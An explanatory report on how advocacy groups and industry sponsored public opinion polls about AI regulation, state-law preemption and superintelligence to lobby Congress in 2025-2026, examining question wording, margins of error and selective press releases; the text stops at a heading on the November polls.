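# Public opinion polls on AI risk as a tool for lobbying Congress in 2025

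## The 2025 votes on AI in Congress and the groups that polled on them

In 2025 the United States Congress argued over who should make the rules for artificial intelligence. Groups with a stake in the answer paid pollsters to ask voters about it, and took the results to members of Congress and their staff. Safety, family and consumer organizations and the technology industry all commissioned these sponsored polls.

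Most of these polls asked about preemption, in which a federal law blocks or overrides state laws on the same subject. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025, according to StateScoop's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, and many state leaders said they were acting because the federal government had not. Other polls asked whether companies should build superintelligence, AI that would outperform humans at almost all mental tasks.

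### What came before Congress

Early on 22 May 2025, the House of Representatives passed H.R. 1, President Trump's tax and spending package, by 215 votes to 214. Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into a section on modernizing federal computer systems. Hendrix and Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* that the House Rules Committee had added an exemption for state laws that carry a criminal penalty. The US Chamber of Commerce and some free-market think tanks backed the moratorium. Dozens of state lawmakers and attorneys general from both parties opposed it.

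H.R. 1 was a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Senate rules bar provisions with no real bearing on the budget from such bills. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, pushed a version that met this rule by tying the ban to federal funding. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025), it offered a share of $500 million for AI development, through a federal broadband program, to states that did not regulate AI heavily. Democrats argued that the wording also put some $42 billion of existing broadband grants at risk. A poll question about a flat ban therefore described the House text accurately, but not the Senate's.

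At 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, during a night of back-to-back amendment votes, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, to strike the moratorium. The Senate Press Gallery's floor log (2025) lists Thom Tillis as the one senator against it (StateScoop wrongly gives that vote to Cruz). The House accepted the Senate's version of the bill on 3 July and Trump signed it the next day, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog. This was the only floor vote of 2025 on preemption by itself, since the House vote in May was on the whole package, including taxes and immigration.

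On 10 September Cruz released a policy framework and a bill, the SANDBOX Act. The bill would let AI companies ask the government to waive federal regulations that got in their way, for two years at a time, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* describes the bill as applying only to federal rules, not state laws. Preemption was in the framework, which lists preventing a "patchwork" of AI regulation among its five aims. The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank critical of the plan, noted that Cruz had already pledged to bring the moratorium back. A poll on either the SANDBOX Act or preemption is therefore weak evidence of what voters think of the other.

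The call to prohibit superintelligence followed on 22 October, in an open letter not tied to any bill. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition that would last until there is broad scientific agreement that the work can be done safely and controllably, and also "strong public buy-in". The statement does not mention Congress, but its second condition gives polling an unusual role by making public opinion part of the test for lifting the ban. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of the month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. By September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence in the Senate, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.

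On November 17, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that Republican leaders were circulating language to revive preemption of state AI laws through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense bill. Lawmakers often attach unrelated measures to the NDAA because Congress treats it as must-pass. Trump endorsed the idea in a post the following evening, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Urges Congress to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) reported. Scalise had not released the text, so anyone who polled on the plan that month had to describe a provision that nobody outside the negotiations had read.

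The attempt lasted about two weeks. On 2 December Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit", and the compromise NDAA came out on 7 December without it. A day later Trump promised executive action, according to Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws* (2025). In the resulting executive order, printed in the Federal Register (2025) on 16 December, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their broadband money. He also asked two White House advisers to draft a preemption law, which would need to pass Congress and would spare state protections for children.

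### Who paid for the polls

Three of the sponsors worry mainly that advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank, wants mandatory safety rules for the most powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, works on extreme risks from technology in general. It organized the October statement and released a poll alongside it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, presents the poll as proof that the public does not want superintelligence. ControlAI, which has the narrowest aim of the three, seeks a global prohibition on superintelligence and declines to support policies, such as a moratorium on data centers, that do not address extinction.

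Common Sense Media, best known for rating films, apps and games for parents, opposed the moratorium because it wanted states to stay free to protect children. In Common Sense Media's *Statement on U.S. Senate Vote Against 10-Year AI Safety Law Ban* (2025), its chief executive, James Steyer, called the July vote a victory for "every child growing up in today's AI-powered world". The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, opposed the moratorium out of concern for families and communities. It ran polls on the subject in June, September and November 2025, and in the last, Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*, it asked about the NDAA plan within days of Scalise's remarks. Demand Progress, a progressive group that campaigns for consumers and against the power of large technology companies, also opposed the moratorium.

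On the other side stood TechNet, a trade association of technology companies. It wanted one national standard in place of differing state laws.

None of these groups exists mainly to defend states' rights. The states' rights argument came from Republican politicians, including Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who called the moratorium "a violation of state rights", and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida. It gave opponents of preemption a conservative argument unrelated to AI risk.

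Advocates often cited the polls together, as if they all measured the same worry. The Future of Life Institute's October newsletter followed an item on the superintelligence statement with one on a separate poll about oversight of AI companies. But a voter who has never thought about extinction can oppose preemption because of chatbots that talk to children about suicide, or because they think Washington should leave Florida alone. A poll about state laws therefore doesn't show what voters think about superintelligence, and many voters who want AI companies regulated may not want any technology prohibited.

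### How AIPI came to rely on polling

AIPI had made polling its main tool two years before the NDAA fight. It opened in August 2023 with a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters. In the launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, the AI Policy Institute said it would use polling to establish itself as an expert and so build relationships with lawmakers, and would use what voters felt to "pressure lawmakers to take action". It also acknowledged as a weakness that AI had low salience, meaning that it mattered little to voters compared with other issues, whichever side they took on it.

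In the announcement, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) said that the field lacked an organization "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and that it would be that organization. These aims conflict, because a group that wants to shape opinion has a reason to prefer questions that produce more striking numbers. Readers therefore have a reason to check the question before quoting the result. AIPI now describes itself as an independent research organization. Its founder, Daniel Colson, also runs the AI Policy Network, a separate organization that AIPI calls an advocacy and lobbying non-profit.

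Slingshot, the public relations firm that handled AIPI's launch, describes its media work in *The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute*. It offered new polls as exclusives to technology and political publications, and kept statements and polling data ready so that AIPI could be included in each week's AI news. Slingshot says the coverage drew the attention of numerous House and Senate offices and led to face-to-face meetings with the people driving AI policy there. Because the firm is advertising its services, its account of its methods is more reliable than its account of the results.

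AIPI timed its polls to what politicians were doing. In June 2024, shortly after a group of senators published a "roadmap" for AI policy, it asked voters to rank the roadmap's priorities (AI Policy Institute, *New Poll*). That September it polled Californians on SB 1047, a state AI safety bill, using a survey co-written with an economist who opposed the bill (AI Policy Institute, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*). Another survey showed voters politicians' remarks without naming the speakers and asked whether each remark made them more or less likely to support the speaker; Cruz's did worst (AI Policy Institute, *New Poll* on candidates). By 2025, AIPI had a tested method for polling on legislative events and getting the results into the news.

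### How an online poll works

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) is a good example of a sponsored poll because it explains its method more fully than most, although the institute ran the survey in June 2026, after the 2025 votes.

The respondents came from opt-in panels, pools of people who have signed up to take online surveys, usually for small rewards. This method is quick and much cheaper than contacting a random sample. AIPI had its 1,007 respondents in two days. The survey covered likely voters, the people a pollster expects to vote in the next election. Other polls cover registered voters, a larger group that includes many who won't vote. Pollsters use different rules to decide who is likely to vote, so two polls of "likely voters" may describe somewhat different people.

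Pollsters then weight the responses so that the sample resembles the electorate. If people without a college degree are 60% of voters but only 50% of respondents, the pollster counts each of them as 1.2 people and each graduate as 0.8. AIPI weighted by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote at the same time, and it gave less weight to people who failed questions designed to catch inattention.

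Sponsors publish, or should publish, the toplines, which are the full question texts with the overall results, and the crosstabs, which break those results down by party, age and other characteristics. The AI polls repeatedly use two types of question. A forced choice asks respondents to pick one of the stated positions, for example mandatory safety standards or no regulation. An agree/disagree question presents a single statement, such as that powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and asks whether respondents agree. Agree/disagree questions tend to produce higher support because respondents hear no opposing argument and some people agree with almost anything that sounds reasonable.

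The margin of error is how far a result might stray from the true figure because the pollster asked a sample instead of everyone. For a result near 50% from a simple random sample, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), where n is the number of respondents. With 1,007 respondents, this gives 3.1 percentage points either way, but AIPI reports 4.2.

The likely reason is weighting, though AIPI does not set out the calculation. When some respondents count for much more than others, the result leans on fewer people and jumps about more from sample to sample. Working backwards, a margin of 4.2 points is what a simple random sample of about 540 people would give, so the adjustments cost AIPI nearly half of its sample. The same sum for its other surveys shows how much this cost can vary:

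| AIPI survey | Respondents | Margin if a simple random sample | Margin AIPI reported | Random sample with the same margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, national (YouGov) | 1,001 | ±3.1 | ±3.3 | about 880 |
| June 2024, national | 1,481 | ±2.5 | ±5.0 | about 380 |
| September 2024, California | 1,018 | ±3.1 | ±3.5 | about 780 |
| June 2026, national | 1,007 | ±3.1 | ±4.2 | about 540 |

The poll with the most respondents was the least precise, but a reader who sees only "1,481 voters" in a press release would guess it was the most precise.

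Margins of error are larger for subgroups. The 2026 survey included about 339 Republicans, so a result near 50% among them has a margin of roughly 7 points, if weighting reduced precision as much for them as for the whole sample. A five-point gap between the parties could easily be due to chance.

The margin of error covers only sampling error. It doesn't include the effect of wording, which can be far larger. In the 2026 survey, an identically worded ban on local data centers drew 57% against one alternative and 38% against another. The margin also doesn't account for who joins a panel. If people who take surveys online feel differently about AI from people of the same age, education and vote who don't, neither weighting on those traits nor using a bigger sample will correct for it. AIPI had YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023 and says the answers matched closely. That is reassuring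 about AIPI's supplier, but YouGov also draws on an opt-in panel, so the comparison could not detect a bias that both panels share.

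## Commissioning a poll for a vote in Congress

A group that wants a poll to influence a vote first decides which vote to ask about and when to have the results ready. It then hires a pollster and decides whom to interview, which groups of voters to report separately, and how much to publish. The main example here is the poll on the ten-year moratorium that Common Sense Media paid for in May 2025, because the sponsor's reasoning is fairly easy to reconstruct from the poll's dates and questions.

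### Choosing the vote and the date

The House Energy and Commerce Committee had proposed the moratorium by 12 May, when James Steyer condemned it in Common Sense Media's *Statement on House Reconciliation Bill Banning State AI Regulation for 10 Years* (2025). In mid-May the polling firm Echelon Insights surveyed 1,022 registered voters, according to Mashable's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act contains a very unpopular AI provision* (2025). On 21 May Common Sense Media (2025) and its allies sent congressional leaders a letter from 77 organizations opposing the provision. The House passed the bill the next morning. Common Sense Media, which sponsored the poll, released it a week after the vote, on 29 May, in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025).

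By then the poll could no longer affect the House vote, but senators could still strike the moratorium without giving up the tax cuts. Steyer aimed his statement in the release at them, and the poll was the third of his three reasons for removing the provision. Common Sense Media cited the results again in *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate*, which publicized a petition.

Demand Progress chose its September poll less carefully. It had the Bullfinch Group put four questions about AI in an online survey of 2,000 adults, 1,700 of them registered voters. The survey ran from 6 to 11 September, and on the 10th Cruz published the SANDBOX Act, which would let companies apply for waivers from federal rules. None of the four questions in *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) mentions such waivers. Among registered voters, 79% wanted AI companies to prove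 their systems safe before release, and 57% preferred more oversight to faster progress. On 6 October, the group published these results as an argument against Cruz's bill in *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), alongside figures from the Institute for Family Studies, Pew and Gallup. The results are decent evidence that voters want AI companies supervised, but Cruz's staff could fairly reply that no one had asked voters about his bill.

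The group's second poll was much closer to the decision. Tavern Research surveyed 2,257 likely voters on 24 and 25 November, a week after Scalise said he wanted preemption in the defense bill, and asked about the NDAA by name. Demand Progress released the results ten days later, after Scalise had given up on using the defense bill.

AIPI's January 2025 poll asked about ideas that might come up in the new Congress rather than a particular vote, because the moratorium did not exist yet. The institute surveyed 1,228 people from 19 to 21 January, on either side of Trump's inauguration, and Transformer published the results as an exclusive in *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. In the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025), 73% preferred mandatory safety measures and 7% preferred no regulation. Another question found that 56% supported and 12% opposed a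 law to make the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, permanent, while 32% weren't sure. When AIPI described a bill that would do this and several other things, 38% weren't sure. Such high uncertainty is common when a sponsor polls early on an obscure measure, because many respondents have no view and those who give one are mostly reacting to the pollster's description.

By 2026 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) was polling on bills by name. *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* reported 66% in favor of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress more control over exports of advanced chips, and 13% against. A congressional office can at least match those results to a specific vote, although few respondents had probably heard of the bill before the survey.

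### Hiring the pollster

Echelon works for Republican candidates, including Steve Hilton, for whom it surveyed primary voters in May 2026 when he was running for governor of California (Echelon Insights, 2026). Its co-founder Kristen Soltis Anderson, a well-known Republican pollster, said in the Common Sense Media release that voters did not want the federal government telling states what they could do about AI and children. Coming from her, this was a conservative argument about federal power, and a Republican office would find it harder to dismiss as something a liberal group had paid for. Echelon also had a reason to be careful, since it needs Republican clients to trust its numbers.

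Hiring a Republican firm is a good way to counter the suspicion that a poll favors Democrats, but it does little to counter the suspicion that the poll favors its sponsor, who still picks the subject and normally approves the questions. Within about six months, Morning Consult, another polling firm, gave two sponsors with opposing positions the results they each wanted. In June 2025 it surveyed 2,065 registered voters for the industry group TechNet (2025), and 76% preferred a single national policy on AI development "after learning about AI development laws". That December it polled voters for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies and reported that voters sided with state regulation and against preemption by two to one.

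A sponsor can reduce its influence on a poll by writing it with someone on the other side, as AIPI did with an opponent of California's SB 1047 for its 2024 survey on the bill. Fox News deals with partisan suspicion by having a Democratic and a Republican firm run its polls jointly, as Balara explains in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025). The firms draw the sample from a voter file, a list of people registered to vote, instead of an opt-in panel. An advocacy group could also hire two such firms and use a voter file, but it would pay more and wait longer.

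### Deciding whose answers to report

Common Sense Media reported Republicans' answers separately because Republicans would decide the vote. Democrats held 47 Senate seats, so an amendment to strike the moratorium needed at least four Republican votes. In the Echelon poll, 59% of all voters opposed putting the provision in the budget bill, while Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. A more favorably worded statement of the poll sponsor's case won agreement from 81% of all voters.

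The release does not give the number of Republicans polled. If they were a third of the sample, there were about 340. The margin of error on a gap between two answers is larger than the margin on either one. It is 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n), where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. For 50% and 31% of 340 people, this comes to about 9 points, or about 13 if weighting halved Echelon's effective sample. The 19-point lead is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but with the wider margin its true size could be anywhere from about 6 to 32 points. Half of Republicans is also not quite a majority, so the headline's "strong bipartisan opposition" slightly overstates the result.

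Echelon also asked whether the provision made people more or less likely to support the whole budget bill, and 52% said less likely while 15% said more likely. Most senators cared far more about the tax and spending package than about AI, and Common Sense Media could use the result to argue that the moratorium was making the package less popular. A Republican senator could respond by removing the moratorium and voting for the rest of the bill, without breaking with Trump.

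The number is a weak forecast of how voters will behave. People who already opposed the bill could truthfully answer that the moratorium made them like it even less. Common Sense Media's release doesn't break this question down by party, so readers can't tell how many of the 52% were Democrats who would have opposed the bill anyway.

In November Demand Progress targeted Democratic leaders instead, who could hold up the NDAA because, unlike a reconciliation bill, it normally needs 60 votes in the Senate. On 1 December Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had avoided taking a position on preemption. The release that followed, Demand Progress' *Voters Want Jeffries & Schumer to Fight AI Deregulation* (2025), reported that 70% of Democratic voters wanted the party's leaders to oppose the bill, and that 57% would think less of Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader,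 if they supported it.

Those answers came from questions that Tavern asked only people who called themselves Democrats. Tavern began each question by telling them that the bill came mainly from Donald Trump and some Republicans in Congress. This was true, and Jeffries would have faced the issue in those terms, but it means the answers reflect what Democrats think of their leaders helping Trump at least as much as what they think of state AI laws. Earlier in the survey, before Tavern mentioned Trump's role, 57% of Democrats said states should be allowed to make their own AI laws and 30% said they should not.

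In 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation used the president's name in support of AI rules when it polled Republican voters. The White House was considering an executive order on AI oversight at the time. Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* reports that 89% of them agreed with Trump's recent statements that advanced AI needs some safeguards, and 77% liked the idea of Trump negotiating AI rules with China. These results are useful to a White House worried about its own supporters, but they are poor evidence of what Republicans would say about the same rules if a Democrat proposed them.

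### Publishing the results, and what goes missing

The Common Sense Media release gives percentages and the number of voters, and links to more information, but it omits the field dates, margin of error and full question wording. The Americans for Responsible Innovation release gives even less. It links to the full poll, but its text doesn't include the pollster, dates or sample size. TechNet's summary includes the pollster, the dates and the size and type of the sample. *Years of Polling Show Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, a later compilation by the consumer group Public Citizen, includes an Echelon result that Common Sense Media left out of its release, that 53% trusted state and local leaders more than politicians in Congress to regulate AI. The compilation also describes Echelon's respondents as "likely voters" in one place and "registered voters" in another. Details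 like this are easily lost when the first release doesn't state them.

Demand Progress published the full toplines of its November poll in *National AI Toplines* (2025), so anyone can check the release against them. The release leaves out the simplest question about preemption, which was put to all voters. On that question, 52% thought states should be allowed to make their own AI laws and 35% thought they should not, while Republicans split 47% to 41%. The release also leaves out a question about how voters would react if their own member of Congress backed a preemption bill. In response, 46% said they would be less likely to vote for the member and 30% said more likely, with Republicans nearly even at 40% to 35%. Demand Progress left out some strong numbers too, including 86% support for minimum national safety standards, so it may simply have wanted a release about Democratic leaders.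 Still, a staff member who read only the release would think public opinion was more lopsided than the poll found.

The "Independent" figures in the release are a more serious error. Demand Progress reported that 79% of independent voters wanted Democratic leaders to oppose preemption, but Tavern had asked this only of people who called themselves Democrats. The toplines show 0% in the Republican column but still have figures for independents, presumably because Tavern sorted these self-described Democrats into columns by some other measure, such as party registration.

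The poll can't have included many "independents". Tavern doesn't give the number, but it can be estimated from how close the combined figures are to the Democratic ones. If the figure is 70% for Democrats, 79% for independents and 71% overall, there must be few independents. Applying this method to the whole block of questions, and allowing for rounding, suggests that the "independents" were roughly 8% to 17% of those asked, or about 60 to 125 people. That gives a margin of error of 9 to 13 points even before weighting. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported two of the figures for independents without any warning.

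Tavern lists 2,257 people for the survey, 1,842 for the first question about the NDAA and 1,468 for the last question, which suggests that people quit partway through. If those who quit cared less about AI than those who stayed, the later results overstate how much voters care. A sponsor can reduce this problem by keeping the survey short and putting the question it needs most near the start.

It helps when a pollster prints the size of each small subgroup. AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 55 Hispanic respondents in its June 2026 survey of 1,007 voters. A result near 50% in a group of 55 has a margin of error of at least 13 points, so nobody should quote it as the view of Hispanic voters. A sponsor that needs results for a particular group can pay for an oversample, meaning extra interviews with that group alone. Echelon did this for the Hilton campaign, adding 200 likely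 Republican primary voters to a base sample of 600.

In September 2025, the Institute for Family Studies had YouGov ask 2,000 adults four questions about AI. Its report, *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*, prints all four in an appendix. One asked which should be the higher priority for Congress: stopping states from making AI laws that "could burden tech companies and slow industry growth", or passing guardrails to protect children from harms such as addiction, sexual exploitation and suicide. YouGov randomized the order of the two answers so that neither gained from coming first. Ninety percent of respondents chose the guardrails, including 89% of Trump supporters and 95% of Harris voters.

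The question's published wording shows that the 90% doesn't support the institute's conclusion that voters "clearly do not want Congress blocking states". Congress could do both things, and someone who favors preemption may still think that protecting children from sexual exploitation matters more. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1* reports the institute's November poll, which asked about preemption directly and found 57% opposed. A sponsor can also raise its headline number a good deal by making it hard to give no opinion. Only two of the 2,000 people polled in September answered "I don't know" to the priorities question, which suggests that YouGov did not offer this answer prominently. In AIPI's January poll, at least 20% said they weren't sure on every policy question.

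### Polling a single state or district

A national poll of 1,022 people includes about ten from a state with 1% of the country's voters, and two or three from a typical House district. Members of Congress answer to the voters in their own state or district, so they can easily dismiss a national result by saying that people there think differently. In 2026 several sponsors paid for polls meant to measure opinion in individual states or districts.

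The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled voters in places where members of Congress had most reason to fear losing their seats. In January it surveyed 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts, and in February it surveyed 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that 81% in each survey preferred regulatory guardrails to no regulation. But the overall House results combine all ten districts, so the member from Iowa's 3rd district can learn from them how voters in closely fought districts feel on average, but very little about voters in that district. With about 283 respondents per district, a figure for one district would have a margin of error of roughly 6 points before weighting and nearly 8 after.

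AIPI also left its questions on state laws out of the release, but they appear in its *Generic Toplines* (2026). Across the ten districts, 52% said states should be allowed to set their own AI regulations and 33% said they should not. When the question specified that states could do so even if the federal government also regulated AI, support fell to 49% and opposition rose to 37%. Republicans preferred leaving regulation to the federal government alone, by 45% to 42%. That was probably the most relevant result in the survey for a Republican member deciding how to vote on preemption.

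Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were working on a bill to stop states from regulating the development of AI models. In May 2026 the Tech Oversight Project hired Public Policy Polling, which usually works for Democrats, to survey both members' districts. It published the first results in *Obernolte's Constituents Oppose Congressman's Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) on 22 May, less than two weeks before California's primary. In early June it published both polls in *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026). In Obernolte's district, 56% opposed weakening California's laws on catastrophic AI risk, and 43% said they would be less likely to support a candidate who wanted to. In Trahan's district, the figures were 63% and 58%.

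Neither member could object that the respondents lived outside the district. Obernolte could still object to a Democratic pollster and to the description of his bill as "weakening" the law. He could also point out that Public Policy Polling's *California CD 23 Survey Results* (2026) describes the sample as likely primary voters, while the press release calls them likely voters, which is a different group because fewer people vote in primaries. But 51% of the sample approved of Trump and 44% disapproved, so he could not easily claim that the pollster had interviewed only his opponents. In Trahan's district, the group also reported that 51% had serious concerns about her backing policies supported by the technology executives who were funding Trump's ballroom, though that question was unlikely to produce a favorable result for a Democrat.

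The margins of error for these polls are not directly comparable. Bullfinch and Public Policy Polling reported exactly what the formula gives for a simple random sample, so they made no allowance for weighting. AIPI and Tavern reported larger margins than the formula gives for their sample sizes, which makes their polls look less precise relative to the other two than they are.

| Poll | Sample | Margin reported | Margin if a simple random sample |
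|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, January 2025 | 1,228 people | ±3.5 | ±2.8 |
| Demand Progress, September 2025 | 1,700 registered voters | ±2.4 | ±2.4 |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | 2,257 likely voters | ±2.4 | ±2.1 |
| AIPI, January 2026 | 2,830 likely voters in ten districts | ±2.4 | ±1.8 |
| The Tech Oversight Project, May 2026 | 866 likely primary voters in Obernolte's district | ±3.3 | ±3.3 |
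| The Tech Oversight Project, May 2026 | 637 voters in Trahan's district | ±3.9 | ±3.9 |

Statewide polls suit senators best. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for Family Studies surveyed people nationally and in several states, including Utah and Michigan, and asked whether they would vote against candidates over AI.

An AI company also paid for a state poll, though it concerned a bill in the Massachusetts legislature, not Congress. In July 2026, days before a scheduled floor debate, GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reported that 75% of the state's voters supported the proposed AI rules and that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had sponsored the survey. The result suited its sponsor, as TechNet's had, because Anthropic has long been friendlier to regulation than most of its competitors. The pollster,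 MassINC Polling Group, published the toplines and crosstabs on the same page as the headline finding in *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models*.

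## Wording questions about state AI laws

In June 2025, two sponsors reported majorities on opposite sides of the debate over state AI laws. In TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), 76% of registered voters preferred a single national policy to separate state ones. Two weeks later, in the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025), 55% of voters opposed the moratorium and 18% supported it. Both sponsors polled again in November, when Republican leaders were trying to add preemption to the defense bill, and got nearly the same results.

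The sponsors got different answers because they asked different questions. The pollsters, Morning Consult and YouGov, are both established firms that interview people online, and there is no sign that either sample was unusual.

| | TechNet | Institute for Family Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Pollster and dates | Morning Consult, 3–4 June | YouGov, 18 June |
| Respondents | 2,065 registered voters | 763 people who voted in 2024 |
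| Question | Which would you prefer, "even if neither is exactly right"? | Support or oppose a bill in Congress to "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years"? |
| Answers on offer | "A single national development policy around artificial intelligence", or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies around artificial intelligence" | Strongly support, somewhat support, somewhat oppose, strongly oppose, not sure |
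| Result | 71% national, 29% states; when asked again later in the survey, 76% and 24% | 18% support, 55% oppose, 27% not sure |

### What the June questions left out

The Institute for Family Studies' question framed the moratorium as a loss by using the verb "block." That verb is fair to the House text, which said that no state could enforce "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems, as quoted in Mahoning Matters' *Trump budget bill would ban AI regulation*. But YouGov gave respondents no reason for blocking the states. Supporters' main reasons, which the institute sets out in its article, were competition with China, the risk of overregulation by the states and the prospect of federal rules to replace state ones.

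The question was also slightly out of date, since by 18 June senators were working on the version tied to federal money, as the institute acknowledges. Some voters who dislike a flat ban would accept a condition on broadband money and others would resent it more, but the institute's poll did not measure how many there were of each.

TechNet asked respondents to choose between one national policy and 50 states "mandating" things. The national option didn't mention that states would lose the power to pass their own laws, which is the part of preemption that people argue about. "Development policy" is also an odd phrase for regulation. A respondent could easily take it to mean a plan for building up the AI industry, and someone can want a national plan for that while also wanting their state to regulate chatbots.

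Neither sponsor told respondents whether any federal rules existed. This matters more for TechNet, because its first option presupposes a national policy and Congress had none. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that the original provision would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws "without supplying a federal replacement". The 76% of TechNet's respondents who chose that option were therefore supporting a policy that was not in the bill. Respondents to the institute's poll had to guess whether federal rules would replace the state laws. Anyone who assumed they would was imagining a milder moratorium than the one the House had passed, so a fuller description might well have raised opposition.

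TechNet also didn't offer "both" as an answer. The United States regulates banks, pollution and wages at both the federal and state levels, and many people presumably expected the same for AI. Respondents who wanted a federal law plus whatever their state chose to add had to pick the answer closer to their view. The phrase "even if neither is exactly right" is a standard way to get such respondents to choose, but it doesn't measure how many of them there were.

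### The missing "not sure"

TechNet's poll didn't let voters decline to choose between national and state policy, and 71% chose national. On the question just before, about whether a national standard would help America set standards for the rest of the world, 22% said they didn't know or had no opinion. If those same people had no view on the next question either, the share of voters who had a view and favored national policy could be anywhere from about 49%, if all of them picked national, to the full 71%, if all of them picked the states. That assumption is a simplification, but the range gives an idea of how much the missing option could matter.

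Leaving out a neutral answer can be reasonable. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted writing, dropped it from a question about remote work, citing research by Krosnick and colleagues. They found that neutral answers encourage "satisficing", in which respondents pick the easy option to avoid thinking. Dropping the neutral answer makes sense for an experimenter who needs to sort every participant into one of two groups, but less so for a trade association telling Congress what voters want, since a senator would like to know how many voters have no opinion.

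TechNet would probably have found a majority even without the omission, but a smaller one. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a University of Pennsylvania research center with no client in the dispute, asked 1,330 adults whether federal or state governments should lead on regulating AI. In its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% said federal, 15% said state and 33% weren't sure. Among those who had a view, the split was 78% to 22%, a larger majority than in TechNet's first result.

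Dropping unsure respondents could also have helped the other side. The Institute for Family Studies reported 55% against the moratorium, but without those respondents it could have reported 75%. That would have been nearly the reverse of TechNet's 76% to 24%, even though voters' opinions hadn't changed.

### Arguments placed before the question

Morning Consult asked TechNet's main question twice, with nine other questions in between. The second time, it explained that people sometimes change their minds during a survey. Respondents also read twice that legislators had considered over 1,000 state AI bills that year, first in a question about China and then in a reminder above a list of statements.

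Respondents also read that a "fragmented system of AI laws" might make it harder to beat China, that small companies would struggle to keep up with 50 sets of rules, and that state officials might not be able to spot security flaws. They read only one sentence in favor of state regulation, which was that federal regulation is too slow and states should lead.

After all this, support for a national policy rose from 71% to 76%. TechNet's press release (2025) left out the 71% and described the 76% as the view of voters "after hearing about options for regulating AI development". Campaigns often test arguments this way, and the 76% is a reasonable guess at what voters would think if they heard mostly from TechNet, but a poor guide to what they thought in June.

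Even the 71% came after questions about whether China was winning the AI race and a statement in favor of a national standard. Still, nine questions of mostly one-sided material changed the result by only about four percentage points before rounding, so TechNet could have published the first figure and made nearly as strong a case. The choice of answer options had a much larger effect on the result.

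### Why both June majorities can be real

Suppose that both results hold for the same population of voters. If 76% prefer a national policy, then 24% don't. The 55% who oppose blocking the states can't all fit into that 24%, so the remainder must also prefer a national policy:

76 + 55 − 100 = 31

So at least 31% of voters would give both answers, or at least 26% using TechNet's first figure of 71%. The overlap could be as high as 55% if everyone who opposed the moratorium also preferred a national policy. The two samples differ a little because some registered voters didn't vote in 2024. Sampling error could also move the minimum by about four points either way, or somewhat more after weighting.

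The calculation only counts answers, and some of the people in the overlap may have picked TechNet's national option for lack of a better one. But the two views are consistent. Someone who wants Congress to regulate AI has good reason to oppose a bill that blocks state laws without replacing them. TechNet even encouraged people to hold both views. In its poll, 70% accepted the statement that national standards "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". Respondents who believed this could choose the national policy a few questions later without thinking it took anything away from their state.

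So a TechNet lobbyist could truthfully tell a senator that voters wanted one national policy, and an opponent could just as truthfully say that they didn't want Congress to block the states. Neither poll supports the claim that voters had picked a side on the preemption Congress was debating.

### The November polls

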